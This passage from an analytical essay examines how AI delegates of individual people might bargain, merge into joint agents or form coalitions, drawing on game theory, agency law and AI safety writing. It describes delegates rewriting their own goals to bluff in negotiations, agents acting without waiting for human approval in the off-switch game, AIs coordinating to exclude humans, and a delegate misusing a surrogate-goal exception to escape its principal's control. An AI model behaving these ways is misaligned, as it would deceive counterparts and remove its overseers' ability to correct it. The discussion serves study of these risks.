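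*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how the ability to disclose private information can fail to prevent conflict. In its example, one country demands territory from another without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but not if it had to guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If the second country is strong, it therefore keeps the inspectors out. When the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it demands more than a strong country will give up, and they go to war.

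Their remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a program that reveals its private information only to agents whose programs disclose on the same terms and will also carry out an agreed plan. If one agent submits anything else, the rest still share information with each other, but they tell that agent nothing and act together to punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least the expected payoff the others could hold it to, including the efficient ones. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, which assumes that the buyer and seller can state their values but not prove them. If the delegates can verify that the parking space is worth £40 to Ines and £60 to Ruth, they can trade at £50.

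DiGiovanni and Clifton present the theorem as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate, and note that today's systems lack the abilities it assumes. They cite a 2017 experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues as a sign of what happens without those abilities. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate with hidden information failed to reach agreement with people more often than one that imitated human negotiators. That agent was very primitive by current standards, but conditional disclosure depends less on negotiating skill than on delegates having a way to prove what information and goals a neural network has.

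The timing of disclosure also matters. If the delegates haven't yet agreed on how to set the price and Ines's delegate learns that Ruth would pay £70, it can demand £69. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a party who can prove what she knows to someone who would use the proof to leave her with no more than her outside option. In some equilibria, being able to prove it makes her worse off, partly because others can draw conclusions from her silence. The delegates could protect themselves by first agreeing on a pricing rule, such as "the midpoint of the two verified figures", and only then opening their records to a mediator like the one Forethought describes.

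This order works for a parking space, where everyone knows what kind of fact is missing. But someone with a secret military plan may reveal too much by asking for a rule that rewards secret military plans. Inspection is also limited to the delegates. Ruth may know things about her own wishes that she has never told her delegate, and nobody can inspect her mind to find them.

If conditional disclosure works, its effect on merging is unclear. It would remove the reason to lie about weights, but it would also let separate delegates make deals that secrecy now prevents, so they would gain less by merging.

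### Changing goals before the talks

Dai suggested that agents could build a joint agent under mutual supervision. Ngo objected that proof of an agent's goals is useful to the others only if the agent hasn't changed those goals to get a better deal. For example, if the agents were dividing a cake, one might bluff that it would be furious with less than most of it, then alter itself to make the claim true. An inspection would then confirm the claim.

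Suppose Ruth and Ines can share £100 if their delegates agree and get nothing otherwise, and each values every pound equally. The Nash solution gives them £50 each. Before the talks, Ines's delegate changes its goals so that any share below £70 is worth no more to it than having no deal. The Nash solution now gives Ines £70. If Ruth's delegate makes the same change, no division is acceptable to both, and they get nothing. Better inspection makes the tactic more powerful, because the other side can no longer hope the threat is empty.

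One possible defence is to bargain over each agent's original goals, inferred from records of its training and early behaviour. Ngo doubts this would work between equally capable agents, because the effort put into deception grows with the effort put into detecting it. An agent whose goals have sincerely changed can also look much like one that has become better at hiding its goals.

Personal delegates have an advantage here because their goals are supposed to match a living person's. Ruth's delegate could object that Ines has never behaved like someone who regards £69 as worthless. Ines could still help her delegate by telling everyone that she won't accept less than £70, as human negotiators do.

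The tactic is also bad for Ines if it succeeds, because the joint agent takes over the altered goal and keeps it after the talks end. If it later had to choose between a certain £69 for her and a gamble between £70 and nothing, it would gamble, though the real Ines would much rather have the £69. A delegate that cared about her would have to weigh the better terms against years of service by an agent pursuing the wrong goal for her. The tactic would look worse the longer the merger was meant to last.

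### From "my principal" to a name

If Ruth's and Ines's delegates run the same software with the same instruction, "I want my principal to thrive," they still have different goals, because "my principal" means Ruth in one machine and Ines in the other. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?*, an online essay by Dai, compares this kind of value to an address in a computer's memory. The same address on another computer leads to different data. Similarly, the instruction would lose its meaning inside a joint agent that served both women.

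Replacing the pronoun with a name solves this problem. "Ruth thrives" and "Ines thrives" are statements about the world, and any agent can judge how far each one is true. A joint agent can therefore include both in its weighted sum. The women may still want the same parking space, but the weights can settle that ordinary conflict of interest.

Dai's essay considers a harder case, asking how a person can care more about themselves than about others when nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Vladimir Nesov replied that caring about one particular individual's welfare fits easily into a utility function about the world, at least for an agent that isn't that individual. Dai answered that he meant caring about an individual who happens to be oneself. Nesov's reply doesn't solve Dai's puzzle about people, but it does apply to Ruth's delegate, which isn't Ruth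 and has plenty of records from which to identify her.

A delegate that cared about itself would be harder to combine with others. It might want to be the one that serves Ruth, or to keep receiving her approval, and a merger that shut it down would end both. Copying also causes trouble for such an agent. In an example from the discussion of Dai's essay, an agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent doesn't know which copy it will be, so it expects half a unit from the selfish choice and one unit from the generous choice. It therefore wants the copy to be generous, but afterwards the copy that has the choice takes the single unit for itself. The agent would do better to change its values before being copied. If it cared only about Ruth, its copies would agree from the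 start, so developers who expect to run many copies of a delegate have a practical reason to build it that way.

The founders also have to decide what the name should refer to. The joint agent could keep a copy of what Ruth's delegate believed about her on the day of the merger, or it could aim at whatever Ruth really wants and treat those beliefs as an estimate. If the beliefs turn out to be wrong, an agent with the fixed copy would go on pursuing the mistake, while the other would correct it. The second design is clearly better for Ruth, but if the joint agent learns by asking her, she can gain by exaggerating how much she minds the lorries. Private information would then be a problem again, because the principals could hide what they want even though inspection stopped their delegates from doing so.

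### Rank and the wish to decide

Some wishes are hard to merge even when they are restated with a name in place of "me". If Ruth and Ines both want to be the richest person on their street, a joint agent can represent both wishes but can't satisfy both.

The more people care about how they compare with others, the fewer ways of dividing a merger's gains they will all accept. Suppose Ruth and Ines each have £40 a week while their delegates are separate, and a joint agent would have £100 to divide between them. If each cares only about her own money, both accept any division that gives them at least £40. Now suppose each scores an outcome as her own money minus half of the other's, so each starts at 20. A division of £55 for Ruth and £45 for Ines would lower Ines's score to 17.5, so she would refuse it even though she would be £5 richer. Both women now accept only divisions in which each gets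 at least £46.67. If they care only about the difference between them, the even split is the only division that neither would refuse, and it gives neither a reason to merge.

Most contests for rank are less pure than this. Ruth may want the best garden on the street and Ines the most influence over the council, and one agent could help with both. Where they want the same position, they could take turns or draw lots. Fearon made a similar point about indivisible goods, such as a throne. He thought states could usually settle such disputes by making a payment, linking the dispute to another issue, or alternating, and he considered indivisibility the least convincing of his explanations for war. Two people who both want to come first could each accept a nearly even chance, like the paperclip and staple AIs in Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008).

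The wish to decide for oneself is harder to accommodate. Ruth may want to choose her own doctor, home and friends even if a joint agent would choose better. The joint agent could respect this by giving high utility to outcomes in which Ruth makes those choices, and leaving them to her. That may satisfy many people, as long as they don't mind losing some of the gains from coordination.

But Ruth might also want nobody else to have the power to overrule her. A joint agent that controls her money and information has that power even if it never uses it. To satisfy her, it would have to give up control over part of her life and leave her with the means to defend that part, probably including a delegate of her own. This arrangement might be useful, but it would no longer be a merger for those matters.

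Whether this blocks a merger depends on what Ruth would accept in exchange. If she would give up some independence for better medical care, the founders can give her wish a finite weight in the sum. If no benefit would be enough, her preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which rules out outcomes that outweigh everything else. No finite weight on her independence would then represent what she wants, and a faithful delegate would have to keep her out of the merger.

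Two other conditions can block a merger outright. Both sides may care only about how they rank against each other, or striking first may bring a large enough advantage to make the handover fail. Hidden information and milder concerns about rank mostly prevent mergers with small gains, or limit the terms people would accept for mergers with larger gains. People differ in how much they care about rank and independence, so even the absolute obstacles would probably stop only some people's delegates from merging, and the rest could still merge.

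## Whether a loyal delegate may merge on its principal's behalf

Suppose Alice's and Bob's delegates can merge on terms that benefit both principals in expectation. The joint agent would give Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's a weight of 0.4. Over the next ten years, Alice can expect a utility of 60 from the joint agent and only 50 from her own delegate. But the joint agent will favor Bob over her whenever he gains more than 1.5 times what she loses. If a medical trial has one place left, worth 10 to Alice and 16 to Bob, the joint agent compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 and gets the place for Bob. Alice's own delegate would have tried to get it for her. May a delegate that is loyal to Alice help build an agent that will sometimes act against her interests?

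### Two readings of loyalty

The answer depends on what loyalty requires. It might require only that the delegate do what is best for Alice when it makes the deal (best-deal loyalty), or also that it stay on her side afterwards (lasting loyalty).

The case for best-deal loyalty starts from ordinary contracts, which often bind people against their later wishes. Someone who sells her house in March can't keep it just because she changes her mind in April. If there is no fire, a homeowner who bought insurance ends up with less money than if she hadn't. A lawyer may advise a client to accept arbitration, which leaves the dispute to someone who owes the client no loyalty, but people don't generally consider this a betrayal. If Alice's delegate could never agree to anything that might later go against her, few people would make deals with it. Alice also benefits when Bob can't back out. For example,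 if the place in the trial were worth 10 to her and 14 to Bob, the joint agent would get it for her even though Bob needed it more.

The case for lasting loyalty is that a contract requires Alice to give up something specific but leaves her with an advocate. Her delegate can still check whether Bob has kept his side, object if he exaggerates his needs, or work out whether breaking the contract and paying damages would cost her less than keeping it. After a merger, nobody does this for her alone. Krier describes a personal delegate as a "fiduciary extension of yourself", a fiduciary being someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first, and adds that a delegate's alignment should change as its principal does. A joint agent could keep learning what Alice wants, but it would have no reason to argue that her interests should get more weight in its decisions.

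The legal scholars Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates, and that a fiduciary fails in her duty if her commitment to someone is too flimsy. A delegate that merges after thinking hard about Alice's interests, and because of that thinking, might pass this test. The joint agent would be less likely to pass, since it gives up on Alice whenever the exchange rate favours Bob. The dispute between the two readings therefore mainly concerns whether a loyal delegate may leave its principal without a fiduciary.

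If a contract between separate delegates would bring Alice almost as much as a merger, best-deal loyalty may favour the contract too, because Alice would still have a delegate that could correct mistakes in the terms. The readings conflict most when much of the gain from merging depends on leaving no separate delegates.

### What the law of agency allows

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises American law's rules for human agents who might act against the people they represent. It defines an agent as a person who acts on another's behalf and subject to that person's control. The agent must be loyal in all matters connected with the relationship. The agent may not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The joint agent arguably violates both prohibitions when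 it gets the place in the trial for Bob.

Alice can permit conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Her consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly with her, and discloses every fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgment, except facts she already knows or doesn't want to know. She must also consent to a specific transaction, or to a type of transaction that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. One agent may act for both sides of a deal if it is open and fair with each. The law therefore doesn't rule out a joint agent, but consent to everything it will ever do looks far too broad to count.

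The rules on delegation also make merging difficult. An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If Alice's delegate appoints the joint agent and then shuts down, it can no longer meet that responsibility. Alice and Bob could avoid this problem by appointing the joint agent themselves, since the law lets two people share an agent. Alice's delegate could recommend the merger, but Alice would make the decision.

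Alice could also change her mind. A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if she has agreed not to, although she may owe damages. The main exceptions are some shareholders' voting proxies and powers given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's property if she doesn't repay. The American Law Institute distinguishes a power given as security from an agent's authority because the holder uses it to benefit itself or a third person. An irrevocable merger would resemble such a power. The law lets Alice grant powers she can't take back, which fits best-deal loyalty, but it doesn't treat the holder as her agent in using them, which fits lasting loyalty.

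A bloc raises fewer problems, because each member keeps its own delegate. Suppose Ruth's delegate has promised to follow the majority of its bloc, and Ruth tells it to vote the other way. Under the rules for human agents, it must obey her lawful instructions, and she would then face whatever penalty the bloc has set. To prevent this, the bloc has to weaken her control over her delegate.

These rules cover agents that are legal persons, which AI systems are not. But lawmakers deciding what a delegate owes its principal would probably look to these rules first.

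### Lawyers with several clients

Lawyers face a similar conflict when they represent many people against one opponent. If a company offers a single sum to 100 people it has injured, every way of dividing the money favours some clients over others, just as a joint agent's weights favour some principals over others.

Two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with their own changes, address this. Rule 1.7 covers taking on clients whose interests conflict. In the version set out by the Colorado Bar Association, a lawyer may do so only if she reasonably believes she can represent each of them competently and diligently, the law allows it, no client is bringing a claim against another in the same proceeding, and each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Rule 1.8(g) covers group settlements. Every client must consent in a signed document after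 learning about all the claims involved and each person's share. In a 2006 opinion, the American Bar Association recommended that lawyers also disclose the total sum, their own fees, and how the clients will divide those fees.

The New York City Bar Association's *Aggregate Settlements* (2009) concludes that clients who share a lawyer can't agree at the start to accept whatever the lawyer negotiates, or whatever most of them approve. Courts in Louisiana and New Jersey had already decided the same. Before anyone has made an offer, a lawyer can't tell a client enough about the risks of giving up her veto, so informed consent to such a waiver is "virtually a contradiction in terms".

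A merger would involve a much broader waiver, because Alice would be approving every future settlement between herself and Bob, including those on subjects neither of them has thought of yet.

Critics of the rule reply that a lawyer with 1,000 clients may be unable to explain an offer to each one, and that few group settlements would succeed if every client could veto them. Hinshaw's *City of New York Bar Issues Formal Opinion*, a law firm's summary, notes that in May 2009 the American Law Institute approved different principles, under which a substantial majority could bind the other claimants, subject to conditions that include their informed consent.

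Delegates would weaken the critics' argument about logistics, since 1,000 delegates could study an offer in seconds, though one holdout could still block it. They would also weaken one argument for the rule, which is partly meant to stop lawyers from putting their own interests, or one client's, ahead of another client's. A joint agent with a verified goal would favour some people over others only as far as the agreed weights required. But the argument about unknown risks is stronger for mergers, because a merger lasts much longer than a lawsuit and covers far more of a person's life.

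### Consent without following the reasoning

A patient can give informed consent to an operation without understanding how the surgeon will perform it. She needs to know its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. Alice could similarly consent to a merger without following the mathematics of the weights, but she would have less evidence than the patient, because the first joint agents would have no record comparable to a surgeon's results with earlier patients.

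A superintelligent delegate might know millions of facts that bear on the decision, and it could steer her towards either answer by choosing which to mention. Telling her everything wouldn't fix this, because she would have time to read only a small part of it.

Examples might help more. The delegates could apply the proposed weights to decisions Alice faced last year and show her the ones that would have gone against her, starting with the worst. Someone could then describe new cases and ask her to predict what the joint agent would do. If she kept wrongly predicting that it would take her side, she wouldn't yet understand what she was agreeing to. She could also ask a delegate from another supplier, with nothing to gain from the merger, to argue against it. She might not be able to check its reasoning either, but it could point to specific cases for her to judge.

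None of this would tell Alice about decisions nobody can foresee. She might reasonably let a joint agent buy her electricity, because she can understand the most she could lose. She would find it much harder to give informed consent to an agent that will decide about medical treatments nobody has invented yet. One solution is to limit the merger to familiar matters and ask her again about anything else. But each question takes her time and brings back some of the burdens the merger was meant to remove. If a separate delegate answered for her, she and Bob would again have a coalition instead of a single agent.

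### Delegates that people can correct

Consent matters less if Alice can correct mistakes later. AI researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai notes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a difference in corrigibility seems to rule out a merger.

Suppose Alice can correct her delegate but nobody can correct Bob's, which pursues a fixed description of his interests. If Alice could correct the joint agent, she could shut it down or turn it against Bob, so his delegate would refuse to merge. If she couldn't, her delegate would, by merging, give away her control over it, which is what made it corrigible.

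Even if Bob can correct his delegate too, he and Alice have to decide who controls the joint agent. If either can shut it down, each can threaten to do so unless the terms improve. If both have to agree, Bob can block any correction Alice needs. They might let each person correct only the joint agent's understanding of their own wishes, while the weights stay fixed. That would fix some mistakes, but Alice couldn't stop an agent that was dangerous or that Bob had misled.

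Dai expects competition to favour AIs that coordinate well, so he concludes that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate. If a merger would save each founder 10 per cent of their costs, a delegate that must stay corrigible passes up that saving, while rivals that can merge take it. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much more merging saves than contracts do, and on whether such AIs can merge at all. A law that made all delegates corrigible on the same terms would remove the disadvantage, but people would still have to share control of any joint agent.

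The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai replies that AIs that can merge their utility functions would not need laws for this. People whose delegates stayed out of the merger would then depend on laws that the most powerful agents did not need.

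Corrigible agents can also become harder to correct even if they don't merge. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that can act, switch themselves off, or wait for a human's decision. The human knows whether an action would help but sometimes makes the wrong choice. An agent therefore waits if it is unsure about the action, but not if it is confident enough. When the agent's uncertainty is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the agent waits if the benefit it expects is at most σ²/(2β), where a higher β means a less reliable human.

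Suppose σ is 2 and β is 1, so the limit is 2, and each of two agents expects a benefit of 1.5 from its own action. Either agent would wait if it were alone. Now suppose the two actions together bring an extra benefit of 3. If one agent is going to act, the other expects to add 4.5 by acting too, which is above the limit, so it prefers to act without asking. The same is true for the first agent if it expects the second to act, so both might act without permission.

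Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the two benefits add up, but they find several cases where it can happen when the benefits don't. Their model has one human, and everyone in it gets the same payoff. Personal delegates have different principals with different interests, so the result applies only partly to them. It still suggests that checking each delegate on its own might not be enough when they act in coalitions.

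### Deals that don't depend on a forecast

Delegates don't have to merge to avoid the worst results of bargaining. Even two perfectly loyal delegates could end up in a ruinous conflict, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning AI systems is not enough to address this danger. Delegates can't always base a compromise on a forecast of who would win, because each may expect to win.

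Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for deals that need no forecast. In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Country A's payoff comes first:

| | B sends an army | B only defends its own territory |
|---|---|---|
| A sends an army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A only defends its own territory | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

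Each country could also leave its army at home and either send its leader to claim the desert or make no claim. Normally this would be foolish, because an armed neighbour would invade. But suppose both countries tell their representatives to do this, and to bargain as if each country would still lose 3 when both make a claim. The representatives now face the same choices and numbers as in the table, so they should decide the same way. If they would have gone to war, the leaders make rival claims instead, and each country actually gets 1. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

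This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however the bargaining would have ended. It relies on the assumptions that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives a matching one.

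Such a deal is much easier to reconcile with loyalty than a merger. Alice's delegate wouldn't have to estimate her chances, she wouldn't lose in some cases in order to gain in others, and the delegate would still be hers after the bargaining.

But many good compromises aren't safe in this sense. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, two players could commit to a compromise that gives them 3 each. Suppose that otherwise one would get 4 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to win. Each then expects 2 on average and should prefer the compromise. It still isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because whoever would have won gets 3 instead of 4. Alice's merger with Bob also isn't safe if her own delegate would sometimes have got her more without it.

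Payments can help. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a method in which players commit in advance to how the result of a first stage will determine their real actions and payments. The moves in that stage have no other effect. In the game above, the players could always carry out the compromise and have the loser of the first stage pay the winner 2. The winner would then get 5 instead of 4, and the loser 1 instead of nothing. In the paper's tests of several methods on randomly generated two-player games, adding payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger.

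They also show that the players can almost always gain something by selling an outsider a claim that pays out if the bargaining goes badly.

A safe Pareto improvement leaves each side's bargaining strength unchanged. The player who would have lost gets 1 and the winner gets 5, so people with weak delegates would still do badly. If several safe improvements are possible, the parties must also choose between them, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make this choice harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever one the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. Accepting often still leaves the player better off than before, but it rewards the other side for insisting.

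The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, points out that a delegate may also have reason to refuse a deal that makes conflict less damaging, because the other side may then demand more. It might therefore agree only if it could verify that the other side would have made the same demands without the deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé have programs renegotiate when their original choices would turn out badly for both. One condition for this to work is being able to check how the other program would have behaved in other circumstances, which is difficult when that program is a large neural network.

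The delegates must also bargain as if the clash were still harmful, even though they know it isn't. One way to ensure this is for a delegate to adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to draw threats away from what its principal cares about. But developers might try to keep delegates corrigible with a rule that no AI may change its values without human approval, and this rule could stop a delegate from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to check with a human. Developers would have to word the exception carefully, because a delegate that wanted to escape its principal's control could claim that any change to its values was a surrogate goal.

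## Why coalitions grow and where they stop

When two delegates merge, they change the situation of everyone who stays out. The others may have to join, or they may do better outside. Whether a bloc that starts with two people stays small or takes in the whole world depends largely on which of these happens.

### The pressure to join

Dai expects the first mergers to put pressure on everyone else, including humans and the AIs that faithfully serve them. If agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, other agents have a reason to rewrite themselves to have such functions too, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. He worries that they would probably do this before they understood what their utility functions should contain.

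For a delegate, the change could be gradual. Suppose each merger leaves out the 5 per cent of Ruth's remaining wishes that are hardest to put into a sum. She would hardly notice the first merger. After 20 mergers, the joint agent would serve only about 36 per cent of what she originally wanted, even though each merger looked better than staying out.

Ngo is more hopeful because few agents want their own goals simplified, so they share an interest in agreeing not to compete this way. He also thinks the universe has enough resources for generous compromises, although this won't persuade an agent that values the last galaxy as much as the first. Another participant in the discussion gave what seems a better reason for hope. An AI could aim to keep people alive and give them back their resources later. This goal is simple but still refers indirectly to everything they want. Ruth's delegate could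 join on those terms without describing her wishes in full, as long as the joint agent could be trusted to return her share.

Some agents can join a coalition more quickly than others. Ngo imagines a small council that controls how the most powerful AI develops. A dictatorship could join if its dictator got a seat, while a democracy might be divided over giving its current leader so much power. A personal delegate has only one principal, so in this respect it is more like the dictatorship. A delegate for a family or a town would first have to settle its principals' disputes.

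Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, compares AIs to the European colonial powers. Those powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to benefit from the laws and alliances that kept the peace among Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects AIs to exclude people from their deals in the same way, even if the AIs have different designs and owners and compete fiercely with each other.

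The analogy is a good reply to Hanson's hope that the machines' own laws could protect people, but it is weaker evidence about merging. The colonial powers never became one state, and they later fought two world wars, so a coalition can exclude outsiders without its members merging. Kokotajlo noticed that these groups failed to make peace among themselves, and suggested that groups that coordinate better may also face harder problems, because their world is larger and more complicated. Conquest also depended on weapons, disease and local allies. The people most at risk of exclusion would be those whose delegates are too weak for anyone to want as partners.

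Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes two other ways in which a world of many AIs could unify. One is a second technological transition, after several superintelligent systems already exist, that gives one of them a big enough lead to take control. The other is a treaty, which would let the powers avoid wars and arms races and use the resources of space. But Bostrom notes that some kinds of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, which might outweigh the benefits of coordination, and that creating one by force would be risky while opponents still had significant power.

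### Outsiders can gain the most

In some markets, a delegate does best by staying out of a coalition. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines own the only home batteries in their area and sell electricity from them in the evening. The price per unit, in pence, is 12 minus the total number of units they sell, and the electricity costs them nothing. Each owner's delegate sells the amount that earns the most, given what the others sell.

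| Who merges | Price | Ruth and Omar together | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3p | 18p | 9p |
| Ruth's and Omar's delegates | 4p | 16p | 16p |
| All three, sharing equally | 6p | 24p | 12p |

Ruth and Omar lose 2p by merging their delegates, while Ines, who stays out, gains 7p. The joint agent sells less than the two delegates did because it accounts for how each extra unit lowers the price of everything the pair sells. Selling less would bring the pair about 20p if Ines kept selling 3 units, but her delegate responds to the higher price by selling 4.

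Economists call this the merger paradox. It comes from Salant, Switzer and Reynolds's 1980 working paper *Losses from Merger*, published in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*. In their units, three equal firms each earn a profit of 1/16. If two of them merge, their combined profit falls from 2/16 to 1/9, while the outsider's rises from 1/16 to 1/9.

A merger of everyone always increases the total, but an equal share would give Ines only 12p, less than the 16p she gets by staying out once the other two have merged. She can therefore demand more than an equal share for joining, but if everyone waits for the others to merge first, no merger happens.

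The problem gets worse as the number of sellers grows. Salant and colleagues show that in markets like this one, a merger of fewer than 80 per cent of the firms always loses money. For a merger of equal sellers to be profitable, it must include at least nine out of 10, 92 out of 100, or 970 out of 1,000. Adding a few members may not help. With twelve sellers, two that merge lose about 41 per cent of their joint income, and seven that merge lose about 51 per cent. A bloc that grew one member at a time would have to sustain losses for a long time before it became profitable.

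These results depend on how the sellers compete. If they set prices instead of quantities, merging benefits the members, although outsiders still gain more. A merger that cuts costs may also be profitable. Salant and colleagues point out that firms never lose by merging if the merged firm can fix its output first and make the others adapt. In the battery example, the joint agent would commit to selling 6 units. Ines's best response would then be to sell 3, and the pair would keep its 18p. A joint agent that can prove what its code will do might be able to make such a commitment, so the merger paradox may be less of an obstacle for AIs than for companies.

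The paradox also disappears if a bloc can restrict its benefits to members. When a buying club negotiates a members-only discount, outsiders gain nothing by waiting. Information is harder to restrict. Kokotajlo has argued that a coalition of AI projects would have to keep its own discoveries secret to stop the leading project from extending its lead. He thought a large coalition would leak unless a few people controlled it. A critic replied that a leading project that refused to sell its technology would earn less and fall behind, so the winning coalition might look much like the ordinary world economy. Delegates could similarly trade with a bloc without joining it, as long as the bloc gained more from their business than from shutting them out.

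### Paying for what everyone enjoys

Some benefits reach everyone, including people who don't contribute. In 2000, the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson questioned whether Coase's argument about easy bargaining holds for such benefits when participation is voluntary.

Suppose a noise barrier would cost £75 and be worth £40 to each of the three neighbours. Any two of them could split the cost equally and still gain £2.50 each. If all three split it, each would gain £15. But someone who stayed out while the other two paid would gain the full £40.

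If everyone expects the same two delegates to attend, the neighbours get their barrier, but each delegate wants its own principal to be the one who doesn't pay. If nothing settles who that is, each delegate may decide at random whether to attend. In one equilibrium, each attends one time in six, and the barrier gets built only about 7 per cent of the time. Bargaining takes no time or effort in this example, so faster negotiators wouldn't help.

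People can also free-ride by contributing less. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) models three players who each decide how much to contribute to something they all enjoy. If they act separately, each gets a payoff of about 0.438. If two of them coordinate, they contribute more, but the third cuts its contribution from 1/4 to 1/6. The two then get about 0.431 each, and the third gets 0.472. The third player would get only 0.45 from an agreement among all three that shared the gains equally, so it would rather let the other two cooperate without it.

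Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers the same problem among far more people. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the shared good a thousandth as much as the simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switched, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, making them a thousand times better off.

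A dictator who owned every galaxy and had the same tastes would build only simulations. Spreading power among many people therefore makes large gains possible, but only if those people can coordinate. Forethought initially hoped that superintelligent AIs could arrange this coordination through voluntary contracts, but later came to doubt it.

One such contract takes effect only if at least 90 per cent of people sign, so each person has a reason to refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought works out an equilibrium for 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1 per cent as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Each person signs with about 89.5 per cent probability, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

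With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent, the contract has about a 0.001 per cent chance of success. Yet if it took effect, each person who signed would get $900 in benefits for $1. Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation to refuse, but a single mistaken or stubborn refusal would then stop the contract from taking effect.

Agents could also free-ride by changing their goals, the tactic Ngo warned about in merger talks. If an agent stopped caring about the shared good before anyone proposed the contract, the organisers would have no reason to include it. The others might then provide the good without its help, which would serve the agent's original goals, but if every agent did this, none would contribute.

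Delegates that run on the same software may be able to avoid free-riding. A delegate that decides to stay away from the noise-barrier talks might expect the other two, which reason in the same way, to stay away as well. All three would then attend, because a gain of £15 each is better than nothing. Forethought discusses this kind of reasoning for agents that can't communicate, and notes that it removes the incentive to free-ride. The reasoning depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which agents treat their own decisions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Different instructions from their principals could also make the delegates less alike.

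Forethought favors spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for shared goods. The case for this depends on what people want. If they spend fixed shares of their income on private and shared goods whatever the prices, coordination won't change how much they spend on shared goods. If they care less about private goods as they get more of them, a dictator may fund more shared goods than many people who fail to coordinate.

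Free riding slows the growth of a bloc whose benefits reach everyone. It also gives the bloc a reason to seek power over outsiders. A bloc that can force outsiders to contribute no longer needs their consent and works somewhat like a government.

### When delay is cheap

In the main model, Heitzig examines whether players who repeatedly form and cancel agreements will eventually reach one that covers everyone. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it, and its members divide whatever it adds to their payoffs. In one version, a single member can cancel an agreement, which also cancels any larger agreement built on it. The agreement that covers everyone produces the highest total payoff, and members can make any payments needed to share it.

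Heitzig proves that once the players reach a full agreement, they keep it. Roughly speaking, anyone who would gain by breaking up one of the smaller agreements inside it could have done so before the final merger, and would not have signed. In the model, the players are certain to reach a full agreement if there are only three of them, if they care little enough about the future, or if everyone prefers every possible full agreement to every partial one. Otherwise, they might form and dissolve smaller coalitions forever. Heitzig's one example of this, with four players, relied on an earlier definition of when a move is worth making. The current definition rules out any fixed cycle, but nobody knows whether a random one is possible.

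Faster negotiation makes full agreement harder to reach. Suppose a group loses £1 million for each year it goes without one. Rejecting an offer costs the group £1 million if a round of talks takes a year, but only about 3p if a round takes a second. Krier's agents, which form coalitions in a nanosecond, could reject them just as quickly. When rounds are this short, a delegate can hold out for a better share at almost no cost, although millions of rejections would still add up.

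The rule for dividing the gains can help a full agreement form. Heitzig shows that n players reach one in at most n − 1 steps if members share the long-term gains from an agreement, not just the immediate ones, and if every agreement benefits its signatories in the long run. Delegates might be good at estimating long-term gains. But the model doesn't let one member withdraw while the rest carry on, which is probably what a dissatisfied principal would want. Its result that full agreements last may therefore not hold for delegates with a right to leave.

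### Fear of the next betrayal

A coalition can also stop growing, or never attack outsiders, because its members fear each other. Suppose three delegates have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half of the total power can expel the others and take what they have. No delegate can do this alone, but any two can expel the third. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006 working paper, published in 2008) explains why no pair does so.

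| Delegates that combine | Delegate they expel | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
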